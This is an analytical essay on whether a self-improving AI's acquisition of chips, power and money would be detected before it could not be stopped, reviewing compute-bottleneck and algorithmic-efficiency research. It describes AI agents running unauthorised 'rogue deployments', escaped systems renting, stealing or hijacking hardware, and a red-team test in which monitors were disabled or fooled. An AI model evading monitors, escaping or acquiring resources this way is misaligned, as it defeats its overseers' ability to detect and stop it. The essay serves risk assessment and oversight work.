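# Would a self-improving AI's resource acquisition be detectable in time?

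## What does the question ask, and what counts as in time?

Modern AI runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and money. An AI system that took over the work of improving AI might try to get more of all of these. Buying, renting or stealing them leaves traces, such as an order with a chip supplier, a new load on the power grid, a string of payments, or an unfamiliar customer at a cloud company (a firm that rents out its computers). The question is whether anyone watching for such traces would notice a self-improving system while people could still stop it. The answer depends largely on how much hardware the system needs and where it gets it, because the same purchase can be more noticeable in some settings than in others.

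### Computing power and its scale

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and the word can refer to either a rate or a total, which are easy to confuse. The rate is how much arithmetic a set of chips performs each second, measured in FLOP per second. The total is how much arithmetic a project uses from start to finish, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

The difference between total computation and its rate matters for detection because the rate determines how large a building the chips need. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would finish a project of 10^25 FLOP in a month, a thousand in a little under ten months, and a hundred in about eight years. Ten thousand chips fill an industrial building, while a hundred fit in a shipping container.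 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four would forbid training above a fixed total, somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and only two of those also cap the rate.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Whoever has a training cluster therefore also has the hardware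 to run a very large number of AI researchers.

Most of this hardware sits in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogues the largest of them using satellite images and building permits. It counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they run specialised AI chips and share an owner or operator. The chips differ from site to site, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. One H100 and its supporting equipment draw about a kilowatt of electricity, which makes it easy to convert between chips and power. The table's descriptions of the three smaller sizes are based on Koopmanschap and Barten, and its comparisons with cities are based on Epoch AI.

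| H100-equivalents | Electricity | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A modest building with the kind of chillers a hospital or hotel has |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 2,000 square metres, with cooling equipment oddly large for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About twice the power needs of a small city such as Albany, New York |
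| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | The power needs of a mid-sized city such as San Diego; the largest known sites |

The kilowatt rule is rough. Excluding power for cooling, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by computing power, runs about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, while an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs about 0.8 million on 1,037 MW. An error of that size hardly matters for judging whether a facility could pass for a warehouse.

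### Self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of improvement better or faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The term therefore covers more than a program rewriting its own code.

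AI already does a good deal of this research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites figures from the developer Anthropic showing that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. In November the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

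According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a speed-up of this kind sustains itself only if each gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. Counting chips or measuring power use can't show whether that condition is met. An outsider who sees a company's hardware double still needs other evidence to tell whether a self-improvement loop is running on it.

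### Three cases

In the inside case, the system improves itself on computers that its developer already owns or rents. The developer has by far the best view because it can see which jobs run on which chips, what the agents write while they work, and what they ask for. Outsiders see much less. A cloud firm that hosts the developer sees a large customer using what it pays for, and a grid operator sees a large load that it agreed to supply long ago.

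The developer may have ordered the self-improvement, in which case only outsiders don't know about it, or agents may be doing it without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

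The escape case begins when the system runs outside its developer's control and obtains resources for itself. It can no longer use the developer's chips, so it must get others, and whoever supplies them is well placed to notice. A cloud firm might see a new account whose demand climbs quickly, or a customer who fails a know-your-customer check (a provider's required check of who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for). A bank might see money moving through a new account with no obvious business behind it. If the system hijacks machines instead of renting them, their owner may notice an unexplained load or an unexpectedly large bill. The developer might catch the model's files leaving its network, but if it doesn't, it can no longer observe the system.

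In the concealed-project case, a state or company runs self-improving AI and hides the facility or its use. The hiding is done by people, who have budgets and lawyers. If they work for a government, they may also have authority over the local grid operator, in which case its records never reach anyone abroad. Foreign intelligence services do most of the watching. Koopmanschap and Barten list the sources that the proposals would have them use: satellite and aerial images, electricity data, intercepted communications, financial intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers, and records of where AI researchers work. Hiding a facility's use is a different problem from hiding the facility, since a data centre that everyone can see may run a project that nobody outside knows about. To a foreign observer, this looks just like the inside case.

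One case can turn into another. A rogue deployment inside a company might copy itself to outside machines, and a government might take over a developer's work and classify it. The cases still need separate treatment, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. For example, a cloud firm's identity checks cannot help detect a system that never leaves its developer's machines.

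### In time

Two delays separate the start of an acquisition from an effective reaction to it. The detection lag runs from the start of the acquisition to the moment someone recognises it for what it is. The response lag runs from that recognition to an action that stops or limits the system. A warning comes in time if

*detection lag + response lag < time until nobody can stop the system,*

where the time on the right also runs from the start of the acquisition. Suppose that analysts need six months to recognise a hidden data centre and that governments need two more to act on the finding. Eight months is soon enough if the project needs two years to get out of reach, and too late if it needs seven months. Better satellites would shorten only the detection lag. If the response alone takes longer than the time available, then no improvement in detection helps at all. This is worth bearing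 in mind when reading work on verification, much of which stops at the moment of discovery; Koopmanschap and Barten say openly that they treat detection as the endpoint and leave the response unspecified.

The right-hand side is the hardest to estimate, and it means something different in each case. A developer can cut the power to its own machines, so for a system still inside the developer, the limit comes when it can run elsewhere or defeat an attempt to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged that in spring 2026, agents inside the companies could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. For an escaped system, the limit comes when copies run in so many places that closing one account does not help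 stop it. For a state's concealed project, it comes when pressure from other states no longer works, which depends at least as much on politics as on computing.

What counts as in time also depends on the pace of improvement. In a software intelligence explosion, where progress accelerates through better algorithms and data on a fixed amount of hardware, lags that are harmless today could use up all the available time.

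### Traces that give no warning

The detection lag ends only when a trace is recognized, so a trace can exist for a long time without helping anyone, often because nobody looks at it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered those of employees six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Companies therefore leave much of the reading to automated monitors, and METR's *Progress Report* describes a test of these. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The evidence was in the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which the monitors did not cover. If they had, they would have caught the attempt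 almost immediately.

A trace can also look like ordinary business. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized commercial customer, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of such customers in the millions. They also cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres above 0.1 MW. A method with a false-alarm rate of 1% (the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags) would flag 100 to 300 innocent sites from that group alone, and someone would have to investigate each of them before identifying the real one. In the inside case, resource acquisition would look ordinary without any effort to disguise it, because AI companies routinely buy more chips and run more experiments.

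People also see some traces but understand them too late. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and had access to extensive non-public data. It may well have reached its view some time before publishing. Still, people who were looking for exactly this signal, with the company's cooperation, could not say for certain months later whether it had appeared.

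People without such access had less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration shows clearly only when the unreleased models are included in the graph. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

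### Two opposed intuitions

People tend to hold one of two views on this subject. The first is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, cannot hide because it needs power on the scale of cities. The figures behind this are solid. Epoch AI's catalogue covers 96 data centres with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Sites typically run at 60 to 80% of capacity, so their combined average draw is still roughly 12 to 16 gigawatts. Data centres also need permits, substations and cooling plants, and satellite images reliably reveal those down to about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the size of the largest. On this view, an AI could not grow to rival the leading systems without being visible.

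The opposite view is that a capable system needs little beyond what it already has. Forethought argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating on constant hardware, leaving no large purchase to detect. The first such systems might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. Forethought adds that rapid software progress would quickly make policy measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers, so governments would have to follow the companies' research and test their most powerful internal systems.

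The two convictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. A company that trains frontier models already has city-scale power, and its data centres are in the public catalogue. Satellite images of them raise no alarm, because everyone knew they were there and the images don't show what the chips are computing. In this inside case, "what it already has" may mean a million H100-equivalents. An escaped system starts without such resources, and a concealed project has only as much as its backers can hide, so advocates of the city-scale view have a point in both cases. They would need to show that a few thousand chips, or a few hundred, are too few to carry self-improvement to a dangerous level, while their opponents would need to show that such a number is enough, or soon will be.

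## Would a self-improving AI need more computing power than it already has?

Researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement is over how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments in AI research. Nobody has measured this well. If thinking can make up for much of the shortage, a system could improve enormously on the hardware its developer already has. If not, progress would soon have to wait until someone acquired more.

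### Improvement on fixed hardware

Forethought's 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives three conditions for software progress to accelerate. AI must take over all of the research, better software must yield more research labour, and that labour must grow fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including the tools that people build around a model.

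AI has taken over much of AI research, but not all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The paper's contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most of the work within a few years, and possibly all of it.

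Better software yields more labour from the same chips, which can run more copies of a model if it is more efficient, or the same number of copies of a more capable one. OpenAI already has enough inference compute to produce about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens when working on a task that would fill a researcher's day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to estimate a workforce of about 20 million, which could be off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers.

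This calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models. It may need far more at first. Forethought considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of that system would do the work of a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would reduce the computing power needed.

The condition about new ideas is the hardest to check. Eth and Davidson explain it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the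 doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. The whole infinite series would then take eight months, though some physical limit would intervene first. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as many.

Economists measure this by the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1. Epoch AI estimates returns of 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for the latter, which Forethought treats as the most relevant estimate. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that these figures miss, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing.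 Within that final range, progress may or may not accelerate.

Newer estimates don't settle whether the value is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1. They also point to a bias in the data, which all come from years when researchers' hardware was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have depended on more chips. At the central values, and with no other bottleneck, progress after full automation would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

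### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a better model would have to help researchers for progress to sustain itself. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI models on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Historically, each additional point has required roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The paper puts the returns to research at about 1, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add about 15% to research effort, or the next point will come more slowly.

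Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain, spread over 16 points, averages about 9% per point, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But the gains were growing, so the most recent points may well have raised productivity by more than 9% each.

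Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that one measure of progress is enough. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work a given chip can do. Neither can replace the other. A million copies of an AI are no use for a task that none of them can do, and an AI that can do every task has to spread the same chips over more tasks. In his model, AI never takes over the last human task, but progress can accelerate if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. This relaxes Eth and Davidson's assumption of full automation.

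Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 on the capability side and 1.07 on the efficiency side, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. In simulations that draw each uncertain number from its plausible range, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. That share rises from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% should be treated with caution because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He deliberately leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, where sceptics think progress would stall.

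### The objection that experiments need compute

Machine learning is an empirical field. Researchers rarely know which idea will work until they try it, and trying it takes chips. More and better researchers can choose their experiments well and waste less, but on this view they eventually run out of chips to test ideas on. Davidson gives the objection a precise form in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists normally apply to factories and machines:

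*Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)*

Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labour (human and AI together), and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight *a* is how much compute matters relative to labour at the start, and Davidson sets it at 0.5.

The exponent r expresses how easily one input replaces the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable, and enough thinking can replace any number of experiments. At r = 0 (strictly, as r approaches 0), a shortage of compute slows progress but never stops more labour from helping. When r is negative, the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, and a fixed supply of compute limits how fast progress can go. With r = −0.2, a millionfold increase in labour shrinks L^r from 1 to 0.06, and unlimited labour shrinks it to zero. Since K is still 1, this leaves a^(1/r), which is 0.5^(−5), or 32. No number of AI researchers,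 however clever, could then make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. With r = −0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times.

The table applies the formula to different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and *a* at 0.5. Each entry is the pace of progress as a multiple of today's.

| Exponent r | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
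| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The dispute depends on the value of r, because a small change in it makes the difference between a modest speed-up and an enormous one. Epoch AI's researchers pointed to a value of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end early. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. Even a low ceiling on the speed-up leaves room for fast change. At four times today's pace, what is now a year of software progress would take three months, at least until ideas become harder to find.

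Davidson gives several reasons for thinking that AI research is less constrained than a factory. In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while in AI research it would vary by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, economists find values closer to 0, which imply a weaker constraint, apparently because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days.

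I think his best argument, and the one a sceptic most needs to answer, is that research needs experiments rather than chips themselves, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments those chips can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

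He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given everything that researchers with unlimited time could do to improve their experiments. This argument is weaker because it rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could just accept the low ceiling.

Davidson estimates that r is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (actual compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year, despite any bottleneck. That would equal about five years of AI progress at recent rates.

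He treats the weight *a* as less important than r, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget indicates how much output depends on it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, *a* is about 0.67, and at r = −0.2 the ceiling drops from 32 to about 8. Interviews suggest a lower weight. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), AI researchers guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That fits a weight of about 0.2 and a ceiling in the thousands. The figure of 32 therefore illustrates how the formula works and should not be read as a forecast.

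### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the factory data with data from AI laboratories. They assembled 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering headcount, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so the companies' response should show how readily they can substitute one for the other.

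Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which equals 1/(1 − r). If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms got better, to the point where human researchers alone could set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

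In their baseline version, the input is raw compute and the elasticity is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. In their alternative, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

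The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Compute got cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, so the first version implies that they were substituting it for something else. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments too, so the second version implies that they couldn't do without them. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reveal enough about large models, and that can't be determined from the spending data.

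The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this treats the number of frontier-scale experiments as constant, which could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. In effect, that estimate can reflect only how headcount moved with prices. The baseline estimate is also less solid than it looks. When they calculated compute prices in another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

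More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues called these findings inconclusive and listed no other estimate of how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They cite a very different split of OpenAI's spending, in which 90% of its 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but a gap that wide shows how little outsiders know about the basic quantities. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed.

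Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. This would be expensive, though AI agents could stand in for some of the people. A much cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. It would also help to know how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Some cases are encouraging. For example, Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But it is easier to predict how a known design will behave at a larger size than to find out whether a new design works at that size.

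### Data and training time

A system could also run short of things to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute over this between Davidson and several sceptics. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research depends on unwritten skills, such as judging which project is promising or running a cluster the size of a small city, and that collecting this knowledge would take months or years however clever the collector. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, says a shortage of human experts limits how fast his company can build the practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. Davidson replies that much more efficient learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that AI researchers might find out how to achieve it.

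Davidson's side has the stronger argument about self-improvement in the narrow sense. An AI agent that changes a training method can produce its own data by running the method and seeing whether it works. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the constraint to vary widely between fields. The sceptics are more convincing about what happens afterwards, when a system that excels at AI research has to become good at biology or at running a factory.

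A need for data would also affect detection. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and contracts with specialists leave records, as chip orders do. If an escaped system had to hire experts, they might wonder who was employing them.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models. Part of each efficiency gain could go towards shortening the next training run. When Forethought added this to its simulation, the results hardly changed.

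### How large an explosion might be

In a Forethought paper from August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how much an explosion would speed up AI progress. They give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They give about a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months or less. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, from hardware and software combined. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

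The simulation holds compute constant and begins when AI has fully automated the research. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, the outcome depends on the returns to research and how much room for improvement is left.

The authors reach their median of 1.2 for the returns by adjusting the 1.4 for image recognition. They first double it, because better training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones, and then raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move on to ever larger models with fresh problems to solve, and finally to 1.2 because the easiest gains would already have been made. Each step is reasonable, but each could easily be off by half, and the authors put little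 faith in the specific numbers.

More importantly, they set r at 0, which means that limited compute slows progress but never caps it. The 60% figure therefore already assumes that one side is right in the dispute over experiments. Their figures also apply to a developer that has as many chips as a frontier AI company.

### Would a laboratory's ordinary growth hide the demand?

In the inside case, there may be no acquisition to detect, because the developer's existing chips are enough if r is close to 0 and the returns to research are above 1. The company would just use those chips differently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The public knows about this change only because the company chose to announce it.

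If hardware is the limit instead, the formula makes the pace of research proportional to compute once labour is abundant, so doubling the pace takes twice the chips. Whoever runs the system would then have a strong reason to want more chips, and that demand could in principle serve as a signal. But AI companies are already buying chips as fast as they can. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A developer with a million H100-equivalents that kept up with this growth would add about 100,000 in the next month, drawing roughly 100 megawatts, so an extra order for 10,000 would not stand out.

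It would be hard to tell which chips a company bought because of self-improvement and which it would have bought anyway. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop and consider it obviously under way already within individual companies. Investors also fund much of the hardware in advance, based on what they expect AI to do. A company may therefore order the chips for an intelligence explosion years before one begins, or before anyone there knows whether one will. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so hardware ordered because of a self-improving system might also arrive too late to be useful to it.

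A sharp break from the trend, such as a developer turning away paying customers to free chips for research, would be more informative than growth. An outsider would still have to rule out a large training run or a product launch.

### Systems that start with few chips

The argument from fixed hardware applies less well to an escaped system, because it assumes a large stock of chips to begin with. Research needs chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. With a thousandth of OpenAI's inference compute, the calculation that gave 20 million researchers gives 20,000, and they could run only a thousandth as many experiments. Forethought assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so progress would slow by less than a factor of a thousand. Its median figures still imply that the system would improve about 60 times more slowly than the developer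 it escaped from, taking five years to make the progress the developer made in a month.

So an escaped system has a strong reason to acquire compute even if Davidson is right about r. He argues that progress can accelerate without more chips, which is compatible with more chips making it faster. The system might get around the shortage by copying what others discover, since it could obtain published methods and openly available models with few resources. Or it might not need to improve much, if it was already dangerous when it escaped. Otherwise it must rent, buy or steal more chips.

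How much hardware a concealed project would have to hide depends on the disputed question of whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are, a state could do useful research in a building with 10,000 chips and train the resulting model later, or in an openly acknowledged data centre. On the same rough arithmetic, it would progress about 16 times more slowly than a developer with a million chips, which might be acceptable to a government that could also steal or copy the leaders' methods. If only frontier-scale experiments are informative, a project would need roughly as much hardware as the leaders to keep up with them.

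## How quickly does the amount of computing power needed fall?

A building with 10,000 chips may be too small for a given purpose this year but large enough in two or three years, because better methods get the same capability from less compute. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than twofold to more than tenfold. A small hidden operation working alone would probably improve at the slower rates, while one that can learn from stronger models would improve faster.

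### Measuring the fall

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute it took in different years to train a model to the same level of performance, such as a particular test score. If a score that took 10^24 FLOP one year takes 10^23 the next, efficiency has risen tenfold. Better training data also counts as an efficiency gain, because it cuts the compute needed.

For some time, the standard estimate was that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. They fitted a formula linking performance to model size, amount of data and year, and found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months,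 which corresponds to a factor of roughly 2 to 5 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, the later stage that turned models into systems that reason at length before answering.

Later estimates are higher and even less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and estimated that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 6 each year. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, they needed families of models trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three, all from Meta's Llama series, and the estimate ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year depending on the family.

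*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how he averaged the levels. His overall guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one beat the older with about a tenth of the training compute. Critics replied that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more when they run. The second objection matters for detection because a facility needs chips to run a model as well as to train it.

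Anson Ho, a lead author of both earlier papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess, including post-training, is that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He accepts that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any one time, which could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

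### Better data, and designs that need scale

Ho finds his own figure odd. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks two things explain much of this mismatch.

One reason the amount of computing power needed falls is better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers gained most by replacing raw web text with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about. A related technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so they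 show how much compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing model rather than to reach that level first.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by combining seven model designs and seven public datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. With training runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year. The runs were tiny, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Big models can absorb mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one, and many design changes are useful mainly because they keep very large runs from failing.

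Ho's other explanation is that a few innovations help mostly at large scale. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the design Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend holds up to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of typical notable models in 2023, an LSTM would need several hundred times as much compute as even an early Transformer.

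A later change in how developers split compute between bigger models and more data also helps more at larger scales. Together, these two innovations account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring from hardware.

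The extrapolation is the weak point because it extends results from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP across about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. On the other hand, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to a third innovation, models that use only some of their parts for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a constant twofold gain, but other studies find a larger one that grows with scale.

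If this account is right, the headline rate overstates what a small hidden operation can gain, partly because small runs benefit less. The choice of baseline can also inflate the rate. Suppose developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained larger ones every year. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept widening, so progress measured against the LSTM would have looked rapid, even though the compute needed to reproduce the previous year's Transformer would not have fallen.

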